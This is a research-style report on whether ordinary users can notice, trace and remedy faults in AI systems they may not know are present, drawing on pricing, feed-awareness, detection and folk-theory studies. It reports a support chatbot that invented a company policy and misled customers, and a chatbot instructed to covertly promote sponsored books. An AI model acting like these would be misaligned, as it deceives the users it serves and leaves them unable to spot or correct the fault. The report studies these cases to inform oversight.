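# Whether users who cannot tell AI is involved can exercise meaningful oversight of it

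## What it takes for a user to oversee an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems rank the posts people read, set some of the prices they pay, screen their job applications and answer their customer service messages, often without their knowledge. Human oversight, in which a person watches a system and steps in when it goes wrong, is a common safeguard in AI law and policy, but the rules mostly concern professionals whose job is to watch. It is less clear whether ordinary people can do any of this work, especially when they cannot tell that AI is involved.

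In September 2025, a dozen Lucerne eggs from one Safeway store in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79 on the delivery platform Instacart, depending on who was looking. The prices come from *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a study by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and two partners, in which volunteers filled identical baskets at the same moment and sent in screenshots. Of 437 submissions, 193 were complete enough to use. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and for those items the gap between lowest and highest averaged 13%. Instacart had bought the AI pricing company Eversight in 2022 and told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

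Instacart said that it assigned the prices at random and did not use personal data, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The volunteers' data fit that account, since age, income, gender, race and shopping history did not explain who paid more. The company ended the tests that December. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices. James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that this inquiry is a market study, not a finding of wrongdoing.

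A shopper who saw eggs priced at $4.79 had no way to compare that with the price on another shopper's screen. Anyone who found the eggs too expensive would probably have blamed Safeway or inflation.

A user here is a person who uses an AI system's output or is directly affected by it, as opposed to the system's operator or a professional overseer. User oversight is a user's ability to notice that a system is wrong or unwelcome, trace the problem to it, and apply an effective remedy, which means switching the system off, opting out, correcting it, appealing or leaving. The definition includes "unwelcome" because users may object to something that isn't an error, as with the five egg prices. Hidden AI is AI that the user does not know is present, whether or not anyone meant to conceal it.

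In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, the sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) divided the path from injury to dispute into naming (a person realises that an experience has done harm), blaming (the person holds someone responsible) and claiming (the person asks that party for redress). One of their examples was a shipyard worker who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years and took breathlessness for granted. No claim could begin until workers saw the condition as a problem. They wrote that most potential disputes end at these early steps, before reaching any institution. Noticing, tracing and remedy follow the same order, with the added difficulty that the cause may be software the injured person has no reason to suspect.

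### Trained overseers and everyone else

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines professional oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It argues that an organisation has to designate people for the role, train them and give them a place in its structure. In its hospital example, an AI tool flags suspected bleeding in head scans, a radiologist decides what to do about each flag, and a senior radiologist has time set aside to audit the diagnoses. Patients have no formal role in this arrangement, although they are the first to be harmed by a missed bleed. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems and obliges the organisations that use them to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and it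 takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

Users are numerous, and they know their own circumstances. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes cases in which ordinary people caught faults that formal testing had missed. Twitter had checked its image-cropping algorithm for bias before using it, yet users found that it kept white faces in the frame and cut Black ones out. They tested it on new pictures and built on one another's results. Typically, one person starts such an audit, others hear of it, people form hypotheses and test them, and ideally the company fixes the fault.

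Everyday auditing is the nearest existing idea to user oversight, but it is narrower. It concerns socially harmful behaviour and works best in groups. The Twitter users could also see the badly cropped picture and had obvious reason to suspect an algorithm. User oversight also has to cover a person dealing alone with an odd bill.

### Four conditions, and which of them fail

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

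Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. It excludes pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a complaint that nobody considers. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which an exhausted or extremely bored overseer lacks. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, here a wish to reduce risks with due regard for everyone concerned. All four come in degrees, so "effective" means effective enough for the setting.

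Sterz and colleagues had appointed overseers in mind, but they note that the definition is broad enough to cover many other roles. A user who does not know that a system exists has no epistemic access to it. Their account assumes that an overseer knows what a stop button is, whereas this user does not even know that there is anything to stop.

Strictly speaking, users can have causal power over a system without knowing it, since an opt-out buried in a settings menu works whether or not anyone knows about it. In practice, an operator who does not mention a system has little reason to build a control for it, so users may lack both the knowledge and the power. They mostly keep their self-control, except perhaps where the system influences their own choices. They also partly keep fitting intentions, because they already want a fair price or a correct answer for themselves. Professional overseers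 may need encouragement, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests motivating and satisfying work could supply. But users' self-interest does not give them a reason to protect others. The shopper who was offered eggs at $3.99 had no cause to complain on behalf of the one who paid $4.79.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If they are right, a user who could not have known about an AI system is not morally responsible for failing to catch its mistakes, even if they look obvious afterwards.

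### What can stay hidden

"Not knowing that AI is involved" covers several situations, and they damage user oversight at different points.

Sometimes users don't know that a system exists. Feed ranking, price testing and applicant scoring all run out of users' sight. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) points out that a person whom an algorithm has excluded from a job interview would not necessarily know that an algorithm made the choice. That person may therefore never seek redress. Even noticing the algorithm is hard, because a rejection by software looks the same to the applicant as a rejection by a recruiter.

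In other cases the user knows that somebody is answering but not that it is a machine. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out whenever they switched devices. When they wrote to customer support, "Sam" replied that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Sam was a chatbot and had made the policy up. According to eWeek, the logouts came from a security update. Customers had noticed the fault at once, but they attributed it to the wrong cause because they trusted an apparent employee's explanation. Some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions over the invented policy.

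A model may also have produced a product photograph, a hotel review or a news item with no sign that it did. The reader then sees only the system's output, without interacting with the system, and may have no operator to complain to.

Finally, people may know that they are talking to AI but not know its aim. This is covert influence (steering by an AI system whose aim the user does not recognise), not hidden AI in the sense defined above. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had people choose a book, some of them with a chatbot's help. Where the researchers had told the chatbot to push the sponsored books, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias.

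Two kinds of notice correspond to these gaps. Identity disclosure means telling people, usually with a label, that they are dealing with AI or that AI made the content. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires this disclosure for chatbots. Purpose disclosure means telling people what an AI system's instructions are meant to achieve, and for whom. An honest identity notice would have helped Cursor's customers but not the book buyers, who knew they were talking to a chatbot.

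All four situations also affect reliance, which means acting on a system's output. Over-reliance means acting on that output when it is wrong. The most demanding goal Gaube and colleagues set for professionals is "appropriate reliance", which means stepping in on bad outputs and leaving good ones alone. This presupposes that people choose how far to trust the system. A shopper who pays the price on the screen relies on the pricing software without making that choice.

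### How many faults get corrected

A little arithmetic helps to keep these pieces apart. The device below is this report's own and comes from none of the works cited.

Let *p* be the share of users who are aware of the AI. For an aware user, let *q*₁ be the chance that a fault ends in correction, which is the product of three chances:

*q*₁ = (chance of noticing the fault) × (chance of tracing it to the system) × (chance of an effective remedy)

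Each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded. Let *q*₀ be the same product for unaware users. Then

share of faults corrected = *p* · *q*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *q*₀

A notice that makes more people aware moves them from the second term to the first, so it adds

(change in *p*) × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

Salvi and colleagues measured something close to the first two factors. In their study, 22.3% of participants suspected anything, and 80.1% of the books those participants named as promoted really were. Multiplying the two figures gives the 17.9% detection score they report for the whole group, so nearly all of the shortfall came from participants who suspected nothing.

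These invented numbers show how the parts interact. Suppose 40% of users are aware. An aware user has a 0.3 chance of noticing a fault, a 0.8 chance of tracing it to the system and a 0.25 chance of then obtaining a remedy, so *q*₁ = 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.06. An unaware user has a 0.25 chance of noticing the fault, but only a 0.1 chance of coming to suspect software and tracing the fault to the system. Many others will settle on a folk theory, an informal belief about how things work, that attributes the fault to something else. With the same chance of a remedy, *q*₀ = 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.00625.

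| Invented scenario | Aware users | Chance of remedy | Faults corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 0.25 | 2.8% |
| Everyone becomes aware | 100% | 0.25 | 6.0% |
| Remedy becomes twice as likely | 40% | 0.50 | 5.6% |
| Both | 100% | 0.50 | 12.0% |

Telling every user that AI is involved produces about the same gain as doubling the chance of a remedy. Doing both produces more than the sum of the two gains, because the factors multiply. When only the remedy improves, the 40% of users who already know AI is involved receive about 86% of the extra corrections. Felstiner and colleagues suspected the same of programmes that widen access to courts, which may chiefly help people who have already turned their trouble into a dispute.

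The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. It treats newly informed users as if they were just like those who were already aware. People who found out on their own may be more curious or more skilled, in which case a notice will help less than the formula predicts. The formula also counts each user's fault separately, which is right for a wrongly refused loan but underestimates oversight of a fault that a company can fix for everyone at once. If 100 people meet the same fault, and each independently has a 2.8% chance of getting it corrected for all, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. The true figure would be lower, because whatever hides a fault from one user tends to hide it from the rest.

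A notice can fail because either part of the product, (change in *p*) or (*q*₁ − *q*₀), is close to zero.

A notice changes *p* little when people already know AI is involved or never see the notice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a prominent AI label and some saw none, but in every group 98–99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. The label made practically no difference to how far the chatbot moved their opinions. In the invented example, a notice that raises awareness from 98% to 100% corrects about one more fault in a thousand. A purpose disclosure, which showed people the chatbot's actual instructions, cut its influence roughly in half. It did not raise *p* either, but it gave people who were already aware something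 new to notice, which raises *q*₁ in the formula.

The difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀ is small when knowing that AI is involved changes little. Suppose a rejected job applicant learns that software did the screening, but the employer offers no second look. Applicants then have no chance of a remedy, whether or not they know about the software, so both products are zero and the notice corrects no faults. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) gives a test of whether a remedy is real: the affected person must be able to see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. A notice that lists a complaints address nobody answers fails that test. The difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀ could even be negative if people who learn that a computer produced an answer trust it more and check it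 less.

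## How often people know that AI is involved

The worked example above assumed that 40% of users know about the AI. The real share depends on what counts as knowing. Algorithm awareness is knowing that an automated system selects, ranks or decides something one sees or receives. For example, a person may know in general that Facebook chooses which posts to show, or that employers screen applicants with software. A person can have this awareness without being able to recognise a particular unlabelled message, voice or picture as AI-made, and vice versa.

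### Forty Facebook users and a friend called Sarah

The best-known study of algorithm awareness is by Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*. They interviewed 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, all but one of whom used Facebook every day. Facebook's algorithm showed users only some of the stories shared by their friends and the pages they followed. To find out who knew this without giving it away, the researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a story with all her friends, and whether it would appear in their feed. They also asked whether participants ever missed stories they would have liked to see, and why.

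Twenty-five of the 40 people (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They expected Sarah's story to appear. If they had missed a friend's post, they thought they had scrolled too quickly or visited Facebook too rarely.

The researchers then used their application, FeedVis, to show participants which posts had been left out of their feeds. It collected up to a week of posts from a participant's friends and displayed everything they had posted in one column and only what Facebook had shown in another. A second view sorted friends by the share of their posts that appeared in the feed. "Rarely shown" friends had at most 10% of their posts shown, and "mostly shown" friends had at least 90%.

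Some participants had thought the gaps reflected something about their friends. Seven had assumed that certain friends did not post. A few believed that a friend had left Facebook, and one of them put this down to the friend's family problems. The paper takes its title from a participant who had never seen one friend's posts and had concluded that the two were not close. These users noticed that something was missing but mistook the cause, so they had no reason to complain to Facebook.

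The 15 participants who knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others. Seven reasoned that Facebook carried too much material to show everything, and only three had learned of the algorithm from other people or the news. They used Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with about 7 for those who didn't know, and all of them posted as well as read. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to whether people knew.

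Many participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw the hidden posts, including some who had known about the filter. More than half came to appreciate it during the session, once they saw how much of the hidden material did not interest them. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email, and 21 of those said they had started to influence what Facebook showed them, mainly through the settings or by changing how they interacted with friends. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. These changes are self-reported, and the ten who did not reply may have changed less.

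### Why the survey figures differ

In the same year, Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray published an online survey of Facebook users that seems to contradict this result. They asked users whether the feed showed every post their friends created and to explain their answers. Most sensed that some posts were missing. A summary by the consultancy IntoTheMinds, *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, gives the share as 73%, while *Friend Network as Gatekeeper* (2020) gives it as over 60%.

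Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Asking whether a feed shows every post suggests that it might not, and anyone who has ever missed a post can answer no. The question about Sarah contains no such hint. The studies also used different standards for awareness. Someone who thinks posts go missing because friends restrict their audience would count toward Rader and Gray's headline figure, but would have counted as unaware in the Illinois study. IntoTheMinds reports that only 20% of Rader and Gray's respondents suggested that an algorithm might be responsible. By that stricter measure, the survey shows less awareness than the interviews did, perhaps because an interviewer can press for a reason.

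The samples also make these figures less certain. A result of 62.5% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way even in a random sample of 40 people, and Eslami and colleagues did not sample randomly. They used quotas to match the US population on gender, age, race and socioeconomic status, but just over half of their participants worked or studied at one university. An online survey probably attracts people who spend more time online, and in Illinois the heaviest users were the ones who knew.

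In 2018, Pew Research Center found that 53% of American adults on Facebook did not think they understood why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. This is weak evidence of how many knew about the algorithm, since a user can know that one exists without knowing how it chooses posts. Awareness of specific features may be lower still. IAMCR's *Managing Algorithms* describes a January 2019 Pew survey in which 74% of respondents were unaware that Facebook kept a list of their "ad preferences".

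Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021), in *Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("awareness of algorithms"), used a web panel to survey 1,558 people in Norway in 2016 and 1,624 in 2018, and weighted the answers to match the population. They asked how well people knew that algorithms are used to present recommendations, advertisements and content such as news feeds. The share who reported no awareness at all fell from 58.2% to 40.6%.

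| Norwegians reporting no awareness of algorithms | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 58.2% | 40.6% |
| Men | 53.0% | 33.5% |
| Women | 63.5% | 47.9% |
| Aged 15–29 | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Aged 30–49 | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| Aged 50 and over | 77.5% | 59.7% |
| No higher education | 64.1% | 46.2% |
| Shorter higher education | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Longer higher education | 35.7% | 23.9% |

The survey results don't explain the fall. Gran and colleagues suspect it was due to publicity around the EU's new data protection rules and Cambridge Analytica, the firm that obtained data on some 50 million Facebook users. Both stories broke in the months before the 2018 survey. They also acknowledge that their method is limited because people may exaggerate what they know, and because people who know that Spotify picks songs for them may not connect this with the word "algorithm".

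Vocabulary is still a problem in such surveys. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans could identify what "LLM" means (a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots). Among people who used AI every day, 41% could, so most daily users would fail an awareness test that relied on the term.

The same difficulty affects the most widely repeated statistic on hidden AI. In January 2025, Gallup (2025) and the foundation Telescope announced that nearly all Americans regularly use AI-enabled products and that almost two-thirds do not know it. Gallup's survey of 3,975 adults a few weeks earlier found that 99% had used at least one of six common AI-enabled products, while only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week. The "almost two-thirds" appears to be everyone outside that 36%.

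Gallup's figure surely includes some people who had no idea that AI was involved. It may also include people who knew that a shopping site recommends things automatically but didn't think of that as AI, and people who were unsure what the question meant. The difference matters for oversight because a shopper who knows that software chose the recommendations can suspect the software, even if they don't call it AI.

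*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults that February, found that 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI. Almost half had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. But people's idea of AI is fairly narrow. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) found that about three in ten named chatbots as the technology that first came to mind. Robots and science fiction came next at 8%, and search engines got 3%. About a third of adults said they interacted with AI less often than several times a week, which is hard to reconcile with Gallup's 99% unless many of them were leaving out feeds, recommendations and other background uses of AI.

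Search summaries are a useful case because they put AI into a product people already used. Six in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read AI summaries at the top of search results, three in ten said they did not, and 10% were not sure. That 10% is a minimum for the share who cannot tell, because someone who reads the summaries without recognising them as AI would confidently answer no.

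A survey can avoid some of these problems by testing people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* asked Americans to pick out six common uses of AI. Many recognised some, but fewer identified all six. Such tests are rare. Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024), in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, reviewed 169 publications on what people understand about algorithms and found 102 that relied on users' own accounts and only 15 that checked those accounts against facts. One reason is that platforms keep their algorithms secret and change them often, so researchers frequently do not know the right answer. The review also found no studies that followed the same people over time. Awareness has probably risen, as the Norwegian surveys suggest, but those surveys questioned different people each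 year.

The surveys are more consistent about who is least aware. Older people are the least aware in almost all of them. In Norway in 2018, people over 50 were more than twice as likely as younger adults to report no awareness. In a Pew Research Center survey, 38% of American Facebook users aged 50 and over said they understood their feed, compared with 59% of those under 30. People with less education also report less awareness. So do women, although Gran and colleagues caution that men may simply be more likely to claim awareness. In Illinois, light users and people who read without posting were the least aware.

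These differences in awareness are also reflected in people's opinions. Grant (2021), in *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware*, a summary of the Norwegian team's earlier paper, notes that people with little awareness tended to have a neutral view of algorithmic recommendations or none at all, while more aware people were more clearly for or against them. A company that counts complaints will therefore hear mostly from younger and better-educated users, and could wrongly assume that the others are satisfied.

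People can also be generally aware of algorithms without noticing how one affects them. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) examined how people chose posts from r/popular, a ranked feed on Reddit. A post's position strongly influenced whether participants picked it, but they rarely gave position as a reason.

### Recognising AI without a label

When AI ranks a feed, nothing on the screen shows users that it did. People can see or hear AI-generated text, voices and pictures, but in most tests they do little better than guessing at telling, without help, whether AI made them.

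*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that people identify AI writing at close to chance levels, and that those who seldom use AI do particularly badly. One reason is that readers rely on misleading cues. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman had 4,600 people judge self-descriptions of the kind found in dating, job and home-rental profiles. Participants could not tell which ones a language model had written. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but a model can easily produce all of these.

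Readers will also attribute text to a human when AI wrote most of it. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write short opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned some of them that a detection tool would check the result. Most submitted text that matched the chatbot's almost word for word. Another 251 people then compared the pieces in pairs and chose the one "written by a human", without knowing that both writers had used AI and without the option to answer "neither". They picked the warned writer 54% of the time. Tabach calculates that chance would rarely produce this, but the calculation treats all 1,999 choices as independent, although they were repeated judgements of only 41 texts. The result is therefore weak evidence that readers can sense a writer's extra care.

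A minority of readers are very good at recognizing AI-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to label 300 English articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five frequent ChatGPT users was wrong about only one article. These readers had no special training. They relied heavily on words that chatbots overuse, as well as on formality and a lack of originality. Their success shows that the text contained usable clues, at least for models of that period. An ordinary user, however, reads alone, without four other experienced readers to outvote a mistake.

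Results for other media are somewhat above chance:

- **Voice.** Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners correctly identified an AI voice about 60% of the time. When they heard a clone next to the real speaker, they took the two for the same person in about 80% of cases.
- **Images.** Roca and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people who played an online quiz. Players were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and worst on landscapes.
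- **Video.** Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled earlier experiments in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. Average accuracy for video was 57%, with a margin of error wide enough to include pure guessing.

Since AI voices, images and videos have improved since these experiments, people would probably score lower today.

People can mistake a chatbot for a person even when they are able to question it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then decided which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a humanlike character, whereas random guessing would have produced 50%. They chose GPT-4o, an older model given no such character, only 21% of the time. How easily users can recognise a chatbot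 therefore depends partly on what its operator has told it to be. A company that gives its support bot a first name and a chatty manner, like Cursor's "Sam", makes the bot harder to recognise, even if the company doesn't intend to.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they can tell AI from humans. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues showed people a mix of real and AI-generated white faces. Participants judged the generated faces to be human more often than the real ones, and those who made the most mistakes were the most confident. A user who is sure that a caller is a real person has little reason to check.

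All these experiments also make AI easier to detect than it is in everyday life, because participants know that some of the material comes from AI and are looking for it. By contrast, researchers in an experiment described later exposed Reddit users to AI-written comments without telling them.

### When people take human work for AI

Mistaking humans for AI also matters. In Jones and Bergen's test, every participant who chose the machine as the human also took a real person for a machine. Miller and colleagues' participants made the same kind of mistake whenever they judged a real photograph to be AI-generated.

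False alarms become more common when people made most of the material. Suppose that AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 application letters, and that a recruiter judges 60% of each kind correctly. The recruiter would flag 60 of the AI letters, but also 360 of the 900 that people wrote. Six out of seven flagged letters would therefore be written by people. The 60% in this example is close to the accuracy people achieved with voices and images.

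The earlier formula leaves out the harm that false alarms do to user oversight. A customer who wrongly decides that a support agent is a bot may ignore correct advice or abandon a conversation that could have solved the problem. A genuine video of misconduct won't persuade viewers who dismiss it as AI-generated. As people become more suspicious, they catch more AI items, but they also make more false accusations unless they get better at telling AI items from non-AI ones.

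### Forgetting which work was the AI's

People can forget where AI was involved even when they chose to use it themselves. Zindulka and colleagues had 184 adults in the United States and Britain think of solutions to everyday problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean. Each person produced 40 short ideas, half with a chatbot and half alone, and then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot half the time. About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether the idea had come from them or from working with AI, and then did the same for the wording.

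They correctly identified the source of 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy on ideas depended heavily on how the work had been divided. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Idea's source remembered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
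| With AI | With AI | 79.3% |
| Participant | With AI | 64.0% |
| With AI | Participant | 37.7% |

When people had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own. Their accuracy in these cases was well below chance, so they were making a consistent error, not just forgetting. They probably recalled the effort of writing the sentence and took it as evidence that they also had the idea. Psychologists had already found that people who brainstorm together later claim one another's contributions.

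Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Inexperience does not explain the errors, since 139 of the 184 participants used AI tools daily or several times a week. The task may have been harder than real work because they produced dozens of similar short items in one sitting. But they had to answer after only a week, whereas a journal or a court may ask months later which parts of a document came from AI.

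At the time, every participant knew exactly when the chatbot was helping, so a label would have added nothing. But to oversee AI, people need to remember that it was involved until a fault appears. Zindulka and colleagues note that someone who later finds a mistake in such a text may take the AI's error for their own and think less of their expertise. The Facebook users in Illinois made a similar mistake when they blamed their own scrolling for not seeing posts that the algorithm had hidden.

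## What people believe about algorithms they cannot see

People who suspect that software is involved reason much like the Facebook users who blamed their own scrolling, but their explanation is about the system. The better that explanation is, the more it helps them oversee the system. For example, a user who thinks a feed responds to likes will try to fix it by liking different things.

### How a folk theory forms

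*Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) introduces the process with an imagined Facebook user. She is queer, has not told her intolerant family, and has moved to a city where a local Facebook community supports her. She wants to keep in touch with both groups without either seeing posts meant for the other. After reading some articles, she concludes that Facebook works out what each post is about and shows it to people who have liked similar things. She therefore packs her queer posts with tags and keywords so that Facebook won't show them to her family. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something.

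When a result on a platform puzzles users, they guess at the cause, drawing on their own experiments with the platform and on outside sources such as the news. Then they change their behaviour to fit the guess and watch what happens. Revising the guess is harder, because users first have to notice that the platform has changed. Platforms give few signs of this and many changes are small, so people can keep acting on a guess after it has stopped being true. Some also adapt to changes that never happened.

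DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks, sending them a series of prompts and then interviewing them. Most people have less at stake than these users in who sees their posts, and probably put less effort into working it out.

### Explanations that leave the software out

DeVito points out that people only start theorising about an algorithm once they have some awareness that it exists. Without that awareness, they look for a human cause. In the Illinois interviews, Eslami and colleagues found that participants often thought posts were missing because friends had decided to exclude them. A user who believes this may stop responding to the friend's other posts. If the feed favours people the user interacts with, the friend will then appear even less, which seems to confirm the user's belief.

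People can also misjudge their own worth. Around 2014 the dating site OkCupid showed users high compatibility scores regardless of their true scores, as Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) recount in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. People who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as people who saw a low one. Users presumably knew that software calculated the scores, but not that some were false. Someone who got no reply could easily have concluded that they were unattractive or had written the wrong thing.

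When an official decision seems wrong, people may suspect the person named on it. Suppose a program miscalculates someone's housing benefit and the letter carries a caseworker's signature. The recipient may conclude that the caseworker is hostile and complain about them. Even if the department takes the complaint seriously, it will investigate the caseworker's conduct and may never check the program.

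### Ten theories about one feed

People who do know about an algorithm disagree widely about how it works. For *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after they used FeedVis, the tool that reveals hidden posts. The researchers collected ten folk theories, which Quartz lists with examples in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*.

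| Theory | What people believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a post with a photo or video |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who are like you |
| Original content | A photo you upload travels further than one you reshare |
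| Control panel | Hiding posts and changing settings shapes the feed |
| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly crowd out everyone else |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything and nobody can fully understand it |
| Fresh blood | New friends get more space |
| Randomness | Facebook picks some posts by chance |

Several of these theories could be true at once, and outsiders can't check them because Facebook keeps the workings of its feed secret. But the researchers could see which theories people found useful by asking how they would change their feeds. Participants relied on only two, personal engagement and the control panel. Most of the others concern things a user cannot change, such as chance or a friend's posting habits. Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to change the feed. One woman, asked how she would get Facebook to show her a cousin's story,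 replied, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

The researchers had given participants an interface with "seams", visible hints of what the automation was doing. People who saw the seams quickly developed theories and made plans based on them. This is encouraging for designers who want a more open feed, although some of the theories may have come from the interface itself. In Quartz's example of the fresh blood theory, for instance, a participant is trying to explain why a new friend appeared in the "mostly shown" column, which exists only in the researchers' tool.

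Forty interviews are too few to show how common such beliefs are. Researchers in Germany identified five folk theories in interviews with 30 internet users, then tested statements based on them on 331 people, with quotas for age, gender and education. Theories about economic motives, personal interaction, popularity and categorisation were common in this larger group, but a fifth, which credited algorithms with abilities they did not have, was not. Personal interaction and popularity also appear in the Facebook list, so at least some of these ideas extend beyond one platform and one American town. People may hold other ideas more as images than as explicit rules. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) surveyed thousands of people about the metaphors they used for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds, and grouped the metaphors into underlying theories.

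In a larger survey, *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese (2021) gave 2,106 Dutch adults five statements about algorithms in the media that the researchers considered false, including that algorithms work without human influence and that they are free of bias. A significant part of the population accepted at least one. Misconceptions were more common among older people, women, people with less education, and those who relied on friends and family for information. People who had learned from their own experience online tended to have fewer.

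The survey dates from 2019, and two of the statements it treated as false, that algorithms will replace human workers in the media and that they can reason as well as humans, are no longer obviously false. Every correct answer was "false", so some people may also have scored as misinformed only because they tend to agree with statements.

### Drivers who can watch the system at work

Drivers of partly automated cars have better evidence than Facebook users, because they see the system's decisions as they happen. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers, 12 of them Tesla owners, whose cars could steer and control their own speed but might need the driver to take over at any moment.

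Most of the drivers' theories were about what the car could see. One man's car had swerved around a deer but driven straight through large boxes and potholes. Another thought his car avoided only things that looked like traffic cones. Others believed the system became overwhelmed on busy streets, or that it needed some traffic to keep going on empty roads in Montana. These ideas led to practical rules. One driver would not use the autopilot near a crowded boardwalk, and several learned by trial and error which junctions and road surfaces it handled badly.

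The theories were much less useful for "phantom braking", when a car suddenly slows for no apparent reason. One driver wondered whether the camera was picking up an optical illusion, and another suspected the shadows of overpasses, but neither could check. A third driver's car jerked whenever it reached the gravel road to his house, and he kept pressing a button that sent a recording to the company's engineers. The car eventually improved after an update, but he never found out whether his reports had contributed.

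Social media users get feedback that is slower and harder to interpret. Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, held design workshops with 21 people who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants had many cause-and-effect explanations for their feeds, but could not clearly connect what they did, how the feed then changed and how it made them feel. The researchers call this entanglement. The participants' designs for ideal platforms included ways to tell the system directly what they wanted, so it would not have to infer this from their behaviour.

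### Can people predict what a feed will do?

Because platforms keep their algorithms secret, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) built 25 ranking algorithms themselves for *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They proposed that people can predict an algorithm's behavior if and only if the algorithm is available, compact and aligned, however complicated its workings.

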